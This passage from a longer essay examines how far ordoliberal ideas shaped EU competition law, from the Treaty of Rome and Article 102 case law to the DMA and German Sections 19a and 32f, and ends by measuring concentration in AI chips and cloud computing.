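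The statute banned cartels in principle but allowed many. Firms could apply to form cartels for exports, for rationalising production or for coping with a slump, and special rules covered farming, transport, banking and public utilities. A new Federal Cartel Office could act against a dominant firm that abused its position, but could not break it up. Firms had to report large mergers, but the office could not block them until parliament gave it that power in 1973. Even then, parliament let the economics minister overrule the office in the public interest, although Eucken had wanted to keep the ministry out of such decisions.

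In *Ordoliberalism*, Cole and Hartmann examine the records of the parliamentary committee that drafted the law. Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Free Democrats all sat on the committee, and Franz Böhm was its intellectual leader. Cole and Hartmann conclude that ordoliberals significantly influenced the law, but that it was a compromise between several parties. The compromise is clearest in the cartels the law permitted, since Böhm still wanted a complete ban. On dominant firms, he got roughly what he was by then asking for.

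### The negotiators in Rome

The competition rules of the Treaty of Rome date from the same months as the German statute. The treaty's Articles 85 and 86 are now Articles 101 and 102.

Most English-speaking readers know ordoliberalism from *Law and Competition in Twentieth Century Europe* (1998), by the American legal scholar David Gerber. Gerber traced both articles to the German delegation. In a passage that Cole and Hartmann quote, he argued that their structure "closely tracked ordoliberal thought" and had little in common with other European competition laws of the time.

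Pinar Akman, a competition lawyer, challenged the view that ordoliberalism shaped EU competition law in 2009, after reading the treaty's negotiating records. She found that the drafters were mainly concerned with efficiency and the exploitation of customers. She also pointed out that the treaty does not prohibit dominant positions, although she considered such a prohibition a core ordoliberal demand. She concluded that the drafters sought efficiency rather than the protection of competition for its own sake.

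The wording of the article on dominance fits her reading quite well. It gives four examples of abuse: imposing unfair prices or terms, limiting production or technical development at consumers' expense, treating similar trading partners differently, and making customers accept unrelated obligations. All four concern the people a dominant firm deals with, and none mentions driving out a rival.

Cole and Hartmann reply that Akman judged the treaty against an outdated ordoliberal position. The Freiburg school favored prohibiting dominance in the 1940s, but by the time of the negotiations Böhm and his allies wanted only to control abuse, so the lack of a prohibition is not evidence of whether they were influential. This is a good answer to that part of Akman's argument, but it also weakens Gerber's. If the ordoliberals of 1957 tolerated large firms and asked the state only to stop abuse, many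 people who had never read Eucken could have written the same article. The German cartel law of 1923, which the Freiburg founders thought inadequate, already worked that way.

Ordoliberal influence is easier to trace through the people who first applied the treaty. Hans von der Groeben, the first commissioner for competition, had been a senior official in Ludwig Erhard's ministry, where Freiburg School and social market ideas were current. In 1962 the member states required firms to notify agreements to the Commission if they wanted an exemption from the cartel ban. This gave von der Groeben's officials a central role in interpreting the treaty's brief competition rules.

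### What the judges made of "abuse"

The article did not mention rivals, a gap the Court of Justice addressed in 1973. Continental Can, an American packaging company, already controlled a large German maker of metal cans and wanted to buy a Dutch one. The treaty had no merger control, so the Commission treated the purchase as an abuse of dominance. The company argued that the article did not cover changes in market structure. The judges disagreed, holding that a firm can harm consumers indirectly by damaging an effective competitive structure, and that a dominant firm may commit an abuse by buying up the remaining competition. Otherwise, firms that could not lawfully form a cartel could merge instead.

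Continental Can still won, because the Commission had not shown that tins for meat and fish formed a separate market, protected from competition by makers of other containers. The principle survived, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) cite the judgment as authority that Article 102 covers practices that undermine an effective structure of competition. This is the early ruling closest to Freiburg thinking, although the judges based it on the treaty's own commitment to undistorted competition and did not refer to Eucken.

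The 1979 ruling on discounts concerned Hoffmann-La Roche, a Swiss company that dominated the markets for several vitamins. It had contracts with 22 large buyers, who agreed to buy all or most of their vitamins from Roche or received a rebate for doing so. Many of the contracts let a buyer report a cheaper offer and accept it if Roche did not match it. From these reports, Roche learned which rival was undercutting it and at what price.

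The court defined dominance as the power to act largely independently of rivals and customers, a definition it took from *United Brands*, decided the year before. It defined abuse as an objective concept, so the Commission need not prove a bad motive. A dominant firm abuses its position when it hinders competition by methods that differ from those of normal competition. Böhm made the same distinction with his rule that runners in a race may not trip each other.

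In 1983 the court extended this reasoning to a scheme without any exclusivity. Michelin's Dutch subsidiary gave each tyre dealer a discount for meeting an individual yearly sales target, and a dealer could lose the discount on everything because of a few lost sales near the end of the year. The court said that dominance is not an offence in itself, but that it gives a firm a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition. A dominant firm may therefore have to avoid practices that are lawful for its smaller competitors. The court also held that a firm can be dominant while making a loss, as Michelin said its subsidiary was. This may matter for AI developers, many of which have spent far more than they earn.

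*Microsoft* (2007) applied the same ideas to software. Windows ran on nearly all personal computers, and companies needed office servers that worked smoothly with it. Microsoft refused to give rival server makers the technical information this required, and it shipped Windows only with its own Media Player built in. The Commission fined it €497 million in 2004, ordered it to disclose the information and made it offer a version of Windows without the player. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld nearly all of the decision.

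### The equally efficient competitor

By then many economists thought the case law had gone wrong. Judges condemned certain types of contract without asking whether anyone had been shut out of the market, and critics complained that the law was protecting competitors instead of competition. In 2009 the Commission adopted guidance that promoted an "effects based" approach (European Commission, *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, 2026). The courts followed more slowly, and Cole and Hartmann think that judges merely tolerated the approach for years.

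The approach relied heavily on the as-efficient-competitor test, in which officials ask whether a hypothetical rival with the same costs as the dominant firm could match its offer without making a loss. In the software example, the discount brought the effective price of the customer's last three licences down to 40 each. The discount passes the test if officials count only the 20 that each licence costs to supply, but fails if they also count research, which raises the cost to 45.

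The result also depends on how many licences the customer could buy elsewhere. If it needed only five of its ten from the dominant firm, those would cost 300, and the other five would cost 240, or 48 each. The same discount would then pass even with research costs included. A company that wants to give a lawful discount therefore needs to know facts about its customers that it may be unable to find out, and the Commission has to prove those facts years later.

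An ordoliberal of the founders' generation would have a more basic objection. Newcomers are seldom as efficient as the incumbent at first, because they have fewer customers over whom to spread their costs, so the test may allow the conduct that keeps them from growing. Bork would answer that customers gain nothing from a less efficient supplier. But not all ordoliberals were attached to rules about the form of a contract, and Cole and Hartmann list the belief that they all were as a common mistake.

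### Intel

Intel made most of the processors for personal computers, and its only serious rival was AMD. In May 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion. Intel had given rebates to Dell, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Lenovo for buying most of their chips from it, according to Reuters in *Europe's top court rules for Intel to end long-running antitrust case* (2024). *Intel saga may finally be at an end*, by Macfarlanes, describes how Intel also paid manufacturers to delay or cancel computers with AMD chips. The Commission called these payments "naked restrictions".

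In 2014 the General Court upheld the whole decision, treating exclusivity rebates as more or less inherently unlawful, as the Court of Justice had in 1979. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2017. Such rebates remained presumptively abusive, but if a company produced evidence that they could not shut out competitors, the Commission had to examine it. The Commission had maintained in 2009 that it did not need the as-efficient-competitor test but had carried it out at length anyway, and it now had to defend its calculations.

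In 2022 the General Court found errors in the Commission's analysis of every customer, including its estimate of how much of Dell's demand was open to AMD. The court annulled the whole fine because it could not work out which part belonged to the naked restrictions, as the law firm Noerr explains in *No clarity on exclusivity rebates*. The Commission appealed and lost in October 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court* (2024), confirmed that judges must consider any argument capable of undermining the Commission's test, and that they may not uphold a decision using reasoning it does not coherently contain.

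Only the smaller part of the Commission's case against Intel, on naked restrictions, survived. The Commission had imposed a new fine of €376 million for these restrictions alone in 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025), the General Court cut the fine to €237 million because the restrictions affected relatively few computers and some were a year apart. By then Intel was struggling, and Nvidia had overtaken it as the leading chip designer.

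### Google, and a retreat from the test

The Commission did better against Google. In 2017 it fined the company €2.42 billion for the way it displayed shopping results in 13 European countries. Google put its own price comparison service at the top of the page, in boxes with pictures, and showed rival services as plain blue links that its algorithms could push down. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fine in 2024. Its *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) states that EU law does not punish dominance as such, and that judges may not, as a general rule, assume that a dominant firm abuses its position by favouring its own products. The court upheld the finding of abuse in this case because of the features of the market.

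A second Google case, *Google Android* (2026), ended in July 2026 when the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion. Google had required manufacturers of Android phones to install its search engine and browser if they wanted its app store, and to promise not to sell devices with versions of Android it had not approved. The Court accepted that people tend to stay with whatever is already on the phone, and that Google had not shown that they stayed because of its quality alone. It also ruled that conduct can be an abuse even if it does not exclude competitors as efficient as the dominant firm. In digital markets, a court may find that conduct raises barriers to entry without applying the as-efficient-competitor test.

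Between these two judgments the court made it easier to require dominant firms to grant access to their assets. *Bronner*, a 1998 ruling, concerned a newspaper publisher who wanted to use a rival's home-delivery network. It required a dominant firm to share an asset only if the firm asking for access could not do business without it. In 2018 Enel, an Italian energy company, launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million, even though Enel did not meet the *Bronner* condition because drivers could use JuicePass on their phones.

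The Court of Justice, in *A refusal by an undertaking in a dominant position* (2025), held that *Bronner* does not protect a platform that its owner built for others to use. Refusing access that would make an app more attractive to consumers can be an abuse, even if the app survives without it. The owner must then develop the necessary template within a reasonable time, and may ask for appropriate payment. It can still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible.

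Eucken wanted a monopolist to serve every customer, so he would probably have gone further than the court. Hoppmann might have hesitated, because a duty to share can discourage other firms from building valuable products. The court's answer to this concern is that a company that has opened its platform to outsiders has already decided that doing so is profitable.

### The guidelines of 2026

On 3 September 2026 the Commission adopted its first full guidelines on the ways dominant firms may not exclude rivals, and withdrew its 2009 guidance. The law firm White & Case, in *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, finds that the final text relies less on presumptions than the Commission's August 2024 draft did, but does not return to the economic approach of the 2009 guidance.

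A dominant firm's conduct is abusive if it departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding rivals, unless the firm can justify it. The Commission need not show that a rival left the market or that consumers paid more. It considers dominance likely where a firm has held at least half the market for a sustained period, and generally unlikely below 40 per cent.

Exclusive dealing is still presumed harmful, so the dominant firm has to produce evidence that its contracts are harmless, for example because they are short and cover few customers. The equally efficient competitor test is still normally used for pricing, but the European Commission thinks it is of little use for judging most other conduct. The Commission also allows for research costs in innovative industries, which partly resolves the difficulty in the software example.

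The strict *Bronner* rule still governs access to an asset that a firm developed solely for its own use, but not to one that it meant others to use. Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, welcomes a single framework but complains that it gives the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful exclusion. An ordoliberal should take that complaint seriously, because Eucken wanted rules so that firms would not depend on officials' judgement, and "competition on the merits" still requires a lot of it.

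### Which parts are ordoliberal?

The special responsibility of dominant firms is the most recognisably ordoliberal part of the law. It rests on the idea that private power changes the effect of a contract, so a discount that is harmless when a café offers it can be harmful when Roche does. The law's distinction between competition on the merits and other methods also closely matches the ordoliberal distinction between performance and impediment competition. The courts occasionally make the political argument too. In its 2022 Android judgment, the General Court reasoned that people's interest in having more than one source of information online also serves plurality in a democratic society.

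Much of the rest of EU competition law comes from other sources or contradicts ordoliberalism's founders. A firm may lawfully become dominant on its own merits, however large it grows. The Commission may order a company to sell part of its business after proving an infringement, but it has rarely used this power against dominant firms. The treaty's ban on unfair prices resembles the as-if standard, but the Commission seldom enforces it, and in the 1978 banana case the court rejected its finding of excessive prices for lack of proof. The courts also call consumer well-being the law's ultimate aim, whereas Böhm valued the dispersal of power for its own sake.

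Eucken would have worried more about the Commission as enforcer than about any of these rules. The Commission is barred from taking instructions from national governments, but it proposes laws, runs industrial programmes and answers to the European Parliament, and its commissioners take the final decisions in competition cases. Its 2026 guidelines list resilience and diversified supply chains among the benefits of competition. Competition may well produce them, but an authority that must also secure supply chains does not fit Eucken's description of a monopoly office answerable only to the law.

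Gerber's claim therefore holds in a weaker form. Ordoliberals supplied some of the officials and much of the vocabulary, and the judges of the 1970s and 1980s reached several results that Böhm could have defended. But the treaty's text can be explained without ordoliberalism. The Court of Justice also never gave up the presumption against exclusivity rebates, and it has now limited the efficiency test that was supposed to replace the older approach, so the law did not simply move from ordoliberal to Chicago School thinking.

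### Nine years at best

The cases also show how long it takes to discipline a powerful firm one abuse at a time.

| Case | Began | Commission's decision | Last judgment | Fate of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1998 | 2004 | 2007 | Upheld almost entirely |
| Intel (rebates) | 2004 | 2009 | 2024 | Annulled |
| Google Shopping | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 | Upheld for the most part |
| Google Android | 2015 | 2018 | 2026 | Upheld for the most part |

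The Microsoft case began with a complaint and the others began with an investigation. Macfarlanes put the Intel dispute at more than 25 years because AMD had complained years before the Commission opened its file. These totals overstate the delay for victims. Appeals do not normally suspend a decision, so Google had to change its shopping results in 2017, not 2024. The Commission still took three to seven years to reach its decisions, a long time for a start-up that cannot reach its customers.

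Winning in court did not always change the market. Hardly anyone bought the version of Windows without Media Player, which cost the same as the ordinary one. The order to disclose technical information worked better. By the end of 2007, the developers of Samba, free software that lets other servers work with Windows, had obtained the documentation. Google still handled about nine in ten European searches in 2025, seven years after the Android decision. AMD recovered, but mainly because it launched much better processors from 2017.

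Some of the delay was needed to catch mistakes. If judges had condemned Intel's rebates for their form alone, nobody would have discovered that the Commission's figures were wrong. How much that would have mattered depends on whether one worries more about wrongly punishing a firm or failing to restrain a dominant one. Hayek would count the annulled fine as a success for the courts. Eucken would point out that Intel faced little competition for most of the years in dispute, and that the Commission had to wait for an abuse before it could act. Legislators were responding to much the same problem when they wrote special rules for large digital firms, the EU's DMA and Section 19a of Germany's competition statute.

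## Have the special rules for large digital firms worked, and are they ordoliberal?

The Commission spent seven years investigating one practice in one kind of search before it fined Google over its shopping results in 2017. The decision did not cover how Google displayed hotels or flights, which might each have needed a separate case. EU lawmakers concluded that enforcing the law one abuse at a time came too late, because a platform could entrench itself while a case was still being argued.

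They also thought Article 102 missed some powerful firms, because an authority has to define a market and prove dominance in it before acting. Apple sells a minority of Europe's smartphones, but developers who wanted to reach iPhone owners had to accept its App Store terms. An authority must persuade judges that iPhone apps are a separate market before it can call Apple dominant.

Delay is also harmful in digital markets. A messaging service becomes more useful as more people join it, so users tend to gather on one service and a better rival struggles to draw them away. In 2019 three advisers to the competition commissioner, Jacques Crémer, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Heike Schweitzer, called this kind of market power "sticky". The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first formal assessment of the DMA, quotes them to explain why the law sets duties in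 advance. The Commission also wanted a single rulebook for the EU instead of up to 27 national ones, and Germany was already preparing its own.

### How the DMA works

The DMA covers ten kinds of "core platform service": intermediaries (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video sharing, messaging, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising.

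A company normally qualifies as a gatekeeper by its size. It must offer the same service in at least three member states and have had either an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. For three years running, the service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, and at least 10,000 business users a year.

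A company that passes these thresholds may still argue that its service is not an important gateway. In February 2024 the Commission accepted this argument for Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service, and for Apple's iMessage. The Commission can also designate a company that misses the thresholds, after a market investigation into factors such as network effects and how easily customers can leave. In April 2024 it did this for the iPad's operating system, which had too few consumers to qualify but eleven times the required number of business users.

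Designation is not an accusation of wrongdoing. Six months after designation, the firm must comply with Articles 5, 6 and 7 and be able to show that it does. Among other things, Article 5 forbids a gatekeeper to combine people's personal data across its services without their consent, or to stop businesses from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Under Article 6, it must let users remove apps and change default settings, admit rival app stores, and give other companies' products access to the same phone features as its own. It may not rank its own services above similar ones from rivals, or use a seller's private data to compete with that seller. Article 7 requires large messaging services to exchange messages with smaller ones on request.

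Article 5 applies as written, but the Commission can open a specification proceeding to spell out what a firm must do under Articles 6 and 7. By April 2026 it had opened four. In the first two, which ended in March 2025, the Commission told Apple how to handle requests for access to its systems and ordered it to open nine iPhone features to other makers' watches, headphones and similar devices. Apple has appealed against both decisions.

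The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for repeating a breach. It can add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the firm complies. After three non-compliance decisions within eight years, it can investigate whether the breaches are systematic. If they are, it may order a break-up or temporarily ban acquisitions.

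### Germany's two tools

Section 19a of the German competition statute dates from January 2021. The Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt) first establishes that a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets". This status lasts five years and depends on the company's overall position, including its finances, data and presence in related markets. The company need not dominate any one of them. The office can then forbid practices on a statutory list that resembles the DMA's, such as favouring the company's own services. Unlike the DMA's duties, these bans bind a company only once the office issues a decision, and the company may defend a practice by proving that it is objectively justified.

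By the end of 2024 the office had given Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft this status. Appeals go straight to the Federal Court of Justice, which saves years. The court confirmed Amazon's status in 2024 and Apple's in 2025. Section 19a also fills gaps in the DMA. In 2023, for example, Google promised the office that it would give users more choice over how their data is combined in services that the DMA did not cover.

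Section 32f, added in November 2023, applies to every industry. If the Bundeskartellamt finds a significant and continuing malfunctioning of competition after a sector inquiry, it can order remedies without proving that anyone broke the law. Its *Sector inquiries and remedies* explains that remedies must be proportionate, and that only dominant firms and companies with Section 19a status can be broken up.

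Konrad (2025), in *Put the pedal to the metal*, recalls that business associations strongly opposed Section 32f and that scholars called it a paradigm shift. The group behind the Josten draft would have found it less novel, since their draft included provisions for break-up. In March 2025 the Bundeskartellamt began a Section 32f proceeding on the wholesale fuel trade, where many contracts depend on prices published by two information services, Argus Media and S&P Global. Its inquiry had found no sign of a specific violation, which would probably have ended the case under Article 102, but officials saw a risk that traders could manipulate the published prices.

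| | DMA | Section 19a | Section 32f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Designated gatekeepers | Firms with paramount significance across markets | Firms in any malfunctioning market |
| Proof of an abuse | Not needed | Not needed, but the practice must be on the list | Not needed |
| Duties begin | Six months after designation | When the office forbids a practice | When the office orders remedies |
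| Break-up | After systematic non-compliance | Only through Section 32f | Dominant firms and Section 19a firms |

### The enforcement record

When the Commission published its review on 28 April 2026, the seven gatekeepers were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Together they ran 23 designated services. Apple contested its designation for the App Store and the iPhone's operating system, but the General Court dismissed the challenge in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026), the judges treated the App Store as one service across devices because every version connects developers with users.

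The Commission had opened seven non-compliance proceedings by the time of the review. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million (Telecompaper, *EU court dismisses Apple appeals against 'gatekeeper' status on App Store*) for limiting what developers could tell customers about cheaper offers, and Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between personalised advertising and a paid subscription. It closed a third case without a fine after Apple improved its menu of browsers, and the other four were still open.

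Google received its first Digital Markets Act penalty on 23 July 2026. The Commission fined it €890 million for favouring its own search results and for restricting developers on Google Play, its app store (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), the European Commission found that Google ranked its own shopping, flight, train and lodging services more favourably than those of rivals. The fine is a small fraction of 1 per cent of Google's annual revenue.

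Decisions under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) took 13 months for Apple and Meta, and 28 months for Google's search case. That was faster than the big antitrust cases, which took three to seven years. But the DMA was supposed to make firms change without a case, and Google had already lost an antitrust case over its shopping results.

### What changed for users and rivals

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), published with the review, contains most of the evidence. Apple and Google now offer users a list of alternative browsers in random order. Aloha, a small browser, reported a 250 per cent increase in new users, and Mozilla said that daily users of Firefox on iPhones had doubled in Germany and France. These figures come from the browser makers, who want the rule to stay, and they measure growth from a low base. For example, a browser that gains 3,500 users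 a month instead of 1,000 has raised its intake by 250 per cent, but this may have little effect on Apple's Safari.

Before the DMA, the App Store was the only way to install ordinary apps on an iPhone. Now there are at least five rival stores, including one from the games company Epic. It is unclear how many people use them, because public figures are scarce. Epic found that 65 per cent of people who started installing its store gave up, and that this fell to 25 per cent after Apple simplified the process in July 2025. Epic has fought Apple in court for years, so it is not a neutral source, but such a large drop right after the change is good evidence that the design of the old process had been putting people off.

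Messaging has changed least. Since November 2025, people using two new services, BirdyChat and Haiket, have been able to message WhatsApp users. Other providers have expressed interest but not connected. Meta has also opened group chats and must add voice and video calls by September 2027.

People can also move their data more easily from one service to another. The staff count around 40 companies that have built on the gatekeepers' tools for this, and the review puts the number at more than 40. Only "thousands" of people use the tools, whereas a service needs at least 45 million users to meet the DMA's thresholds. A tool for moving between iPhones and Android phones, which Apple and Google began testing in December 2025, might reach many more.

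The record on access to phone and computer features varies widely by company. Apple received 102 requests between May and December 2025 and has released solutions in response to 22. Google's public list shows 57 requests, none of which had led to a solution by March 2026. Microsoft has released seven solutions. Google also offers rival search engines a licence to its search data, but hardly any have taken it up.

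The most convincing figures concern consent to combining data. When asked, more than 45 per cent of users at some gatekeepers refuse, and up to 90 per cent do on some screens. The European Commission collected these figures while monitoring compliance. They show that many users did not want their data combined, but not that the gatekeepers face stronger competition.

The rules also have drawbacks. When Google removed links to some of its own services and gave comparison sites more room, hotels and shops lost visibility. Trade associations told the Commission that some retailers had lost 40 to 50 per cent of their unpaid search traffic, and that small hospitality businesses had seen web traffic or direct sales fall by 20 to 30 per cent. These figures also come from interested parties. *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search* (Rao, 2026) reports a similar complaint from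 Google that complying had significantly reduced bookings and tourism revenue. Some of the trade went to comparison services that are themselves gatekeepers. Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (2026) lists delayed features as another drawback. In 2024, for example, Apple held back a function that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, citing the DMA.

The European Commission concludes from this evidence that the DMA has made digital markets fairer and easier to enter, and that it needs no amendment. Because the Commission proposed the DMA and enforces it, its assessment carries less weight than the underlying evidence. That evidence covers only the two years since the duties began in March 2024. It shows that gatekeepers changed their products and that some rivals gained customers, but not how much of this would have happened anyway, because the Commission did not systematically compare the EU with countries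 that have no such law. The Commission lists a framework for measuring the DMA's effects among its future tasks, and the next review is due in 2029.

### Massarotto's case for an ordoliberal DMA

Massarotto identifies four core features of the DMA: it gives the state a larger role in markets, applies formal rules instead of weighing economic effects, selects firms by size rather than conduct, and pursues fairness and contestability (the ability of rivals to challenge the leading firm). She compares the main German and Austrian schools of economics and argues that only ordoliberalism has all four features. In her account, the Freiburg founders contributed the formal rules and the suspicion of large firms, while Röpke and Müller-Armack contributed the concern for fairness. The Historical School, which Eucken opposed, also wanted a strong state and fair outcomes but approved of cartels. The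 Austrian School, led by Mises, saw no need for such a law. She concludes that the United States, where members of Congress have introduced similar bills since 2021, should not copy the DMA.

As with the Treaty of Rome, resemblance to ordoliberal ideas is weak evidence that they influenced the DMA. But the DMA does have a personal link to the school through Heike Schweitzer, one of the three advisers of 2019, whom Massarotto counts among the younger legal scholars in the tradition of Mestmäcker. The other two advisers, an economist and a computer scientist, had no comparable tie, so Schweitzer's role suggests some ordoliberal influence but does not show that ordoliberalism was the main source.

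Size is the weakest of the four matches. Massarotto acknowledges that size differs from market power, citing local brick markets that were highly concentrated although no giant corporation owned them. The Freiburg founders cared about power, so Eucken would have wanted to supervise a brick monopoly with a few dozen workers, which the DMA's thresholds would ignore. In practice, the DMA is somewhat closer to the founders than its thresholds suggest. Bing met the thresholds but was not designated a gatekeeper, because few businesses depend on it to reach their customers.

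### Is the DMA process policy?

Most of the DMA is not process policy, although an ordoliberal could object that it is, because it imposes detailed duties on a handful of named companies instead of the general, abstract rules that Eucken wanted. Its thresholds are general, even though only seven companies have been designated. Its ban on companies ranking their own services first, like the ban on phosphorus matches, does not control prices or output.

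Specification decisions are harder to defend. The Commission told a single company which nine features of its phones to open, and by when. Google's search page is harder still, because a layout that helps comparison sites hurts hotels and airlines. The Commission says any solution would have to consider the interests of merchants, train operators, hotels, airlines, comparison services and content creators. Whatever design it accepts will move customers from one trade to another, so officials end up influencing which businesses gain, much as the currency officials Eucken described ended up allocating labour.

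Defenders of the DMA can cite Eucken too. His monopoly office would have supervised individual firms closely, even setting their prices, and he did not regard this as process policy. But he reserved such supervision for monopolies that could not be dissolved. Under the DMA, the Commission supervises firms without first asking whether their services could be separated, and it may consider a break-up only after repeated breaches. Supervising first might be right for a messaging network, which loses much of its value if split, but it is less obviously right for a company that owns a search engine and a hotel-booking service.

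Eucken would probably have been troubled more by how the Commission enforces the DMA than by the detail of the duties. The Commission relies mainly on constant dialogue with the gatekeepers. This avoids some lawsuits and has produced changes such as Apple's better browser menu. But it also lets officials and the most powerful firms settle the terms of competition in private meetings, and many respondents to the Commission's consultation asked for more transparency. Eucken wanted an independent monopoly office to prevent this kind of closeness.

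### Do fixed lists age too quickly?

A different objection comes from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research centre generally wary of antitrust intervention. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* argues that competition law is slow but flexible, while the DMA is fast but likely to become outdated. Nearly every duty in the DMA corresponds to conduct by a particular technology giant that a competition authority had already investigated. This is also a problem for Massarotto, because it means the list of duties reflects past cases more than any theory of economic order.

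The Commission can update the DMA's duties itself after a market investigation, but adding a new kind of service takes legislation. In April 2026 two of the ten categories, virtual assistants and cloud computing, still had no designated gatekeeper, although the Commission was investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. ICLE's main example is AI assistants, which may become gateways to other companies' products without fitting any category on the list. ICLE concedes that the reasoning behind the DMA, that enforcement after the fact comes too late, would support extending the law to AI assistants, but warns that early rules could discourage experiments in an unsettled market.

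ICLE is right that the list will become outdated, but flexible standards leave more to officials, which was Abbott's complaint about the 2026 guidelines. Eucken's principle of constancy also supports a fixed list. An ordoliberal might reasonably accept duties that are a few years out of date if this stops officials from inventing new ones for each firm.

Unlike the DMA, Section 32f has no list that can go out of date. It applies to every industry and lets the state act against entrenched power without waiting for an abuse, so its reach is closer to Eucken's ideas than the DMA's is. But it is less predictable, because "malfunctioning" is a broad term and the Bundeskartellamt decides which remedies a market needs. DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce, warns that firms may postpone investment if they can face severe intervention without having broken any rule, and that newcomers,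 who calculate carefully whether entry will be profitable, may stay away. The Bundeskartellamt also expects a complete proceeding to take several years, not counting any appeals.

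## How concentrated are the markets for chips, cloud computing and frontier models?

Whether any of these laws suits the AI industry depends first on how much power its firms hold. Economists usually start with market shares, each firm's percentage of total sales, and often combine them in the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares.

Suppose four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest firms merge, their combined 30 per cent share contributes 900 instead of 500, and the index rises to 3,400. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten equal firms. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

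Measured concentration depends heavily on which products an analyst counts as part of the market. The concentration index also treats every firm as independent, although the large cloud companies part-own some of the leading model developers.

### Chips

Estimates of Nvidia's market share range from about 60 to 98 per cent, mostly because they count different things. The 98 per cent figure, from a February 2024 Wells Fargo report cited in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), covers only graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, the type of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell. In August 2026, the Chinese business site 虎嗅 put Nvidia at about 90 per cent of the wider market for AI accelerators, chips specialised for AI work (*英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻*, 2026). The Hindustan Times estimates that Nvidia supplies about 60 per cent of AI computing power (*Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*,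 2026).

The three-fifths figure is lower because it includes chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by a research institute, converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip. Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. These are estimates from company reports and analysts, and the high end of most of Epoch's ranges is about twice the low end.

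The right measure depends on the buyer. Google can choose between its own chips and Nvidia's, but Google's chips were of little use to a start-up that could neither buy them nor easily run its code on them. Even with a 60 per cent share, Nvidia alone adds 3,600 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, twice the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. With 90 per cent, it adds 8,100. Every estimate of its share is also above 50 per cent, the level at which dominance is likely under the Commission's 2026 guidelines if a firm sustains it.

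Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, according to the investor Tunguz (2026) in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*. AMD, the second-largest GPU maker, had reported $6.7 billion for its data-centre business a few months earlier. Huxiu (虎嗅) puts the price of a high-end Nvidia accelerator at about $30,000 and Nvidia's profit margin at 75 per cent, about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. If that is the margin over production cost, the chip costs about $7,500 to make. A monopoly office applying Eucken's as-if standard would ask Nvidia to explain the other $22,500, though some of it pays for research.

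Software partly explains Nvidia's large share of the market. Nvidia introduced CUDA, its platform for programming its chips, in 2007. AI developers mostly write in frameworks such as PyTorch, which call on libraries that divide the arithmetic among thousands of processor cores. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades tuning its libraries, and they run only on its chips. A firm that moves to AMD has to adopt AMD's equivalent, ROCm, rewrite any custom code, and check that a long training run stays fast and stable. Programmers learn CUDA because most AI chips are Nvidia's, and companies buy Nvidia's chips partly because their programmers know CUDA.

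This cost matters less to large buyers. If moving to a rival's chips costs $20 million in engineering work and saves $5,000 per chip, the move pays only for a buyer of more than 4,000 chips. A university laboratory with 500 chips would stay with Nvidia, while a cloud company with half a million would recover the cost many times over. AI models that write code may be making the move cheaper, which would help small buyers most.

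TSMC makes the leading AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and ASML has no competitor in the most advanced lithography machines. More competition among chip designers would not end the industry's dependence on these two companies. If Nvidia lost half its customers to Google, TSMC would make most of the replacement chips.

### Cloud computing

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026).

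| Provider | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |

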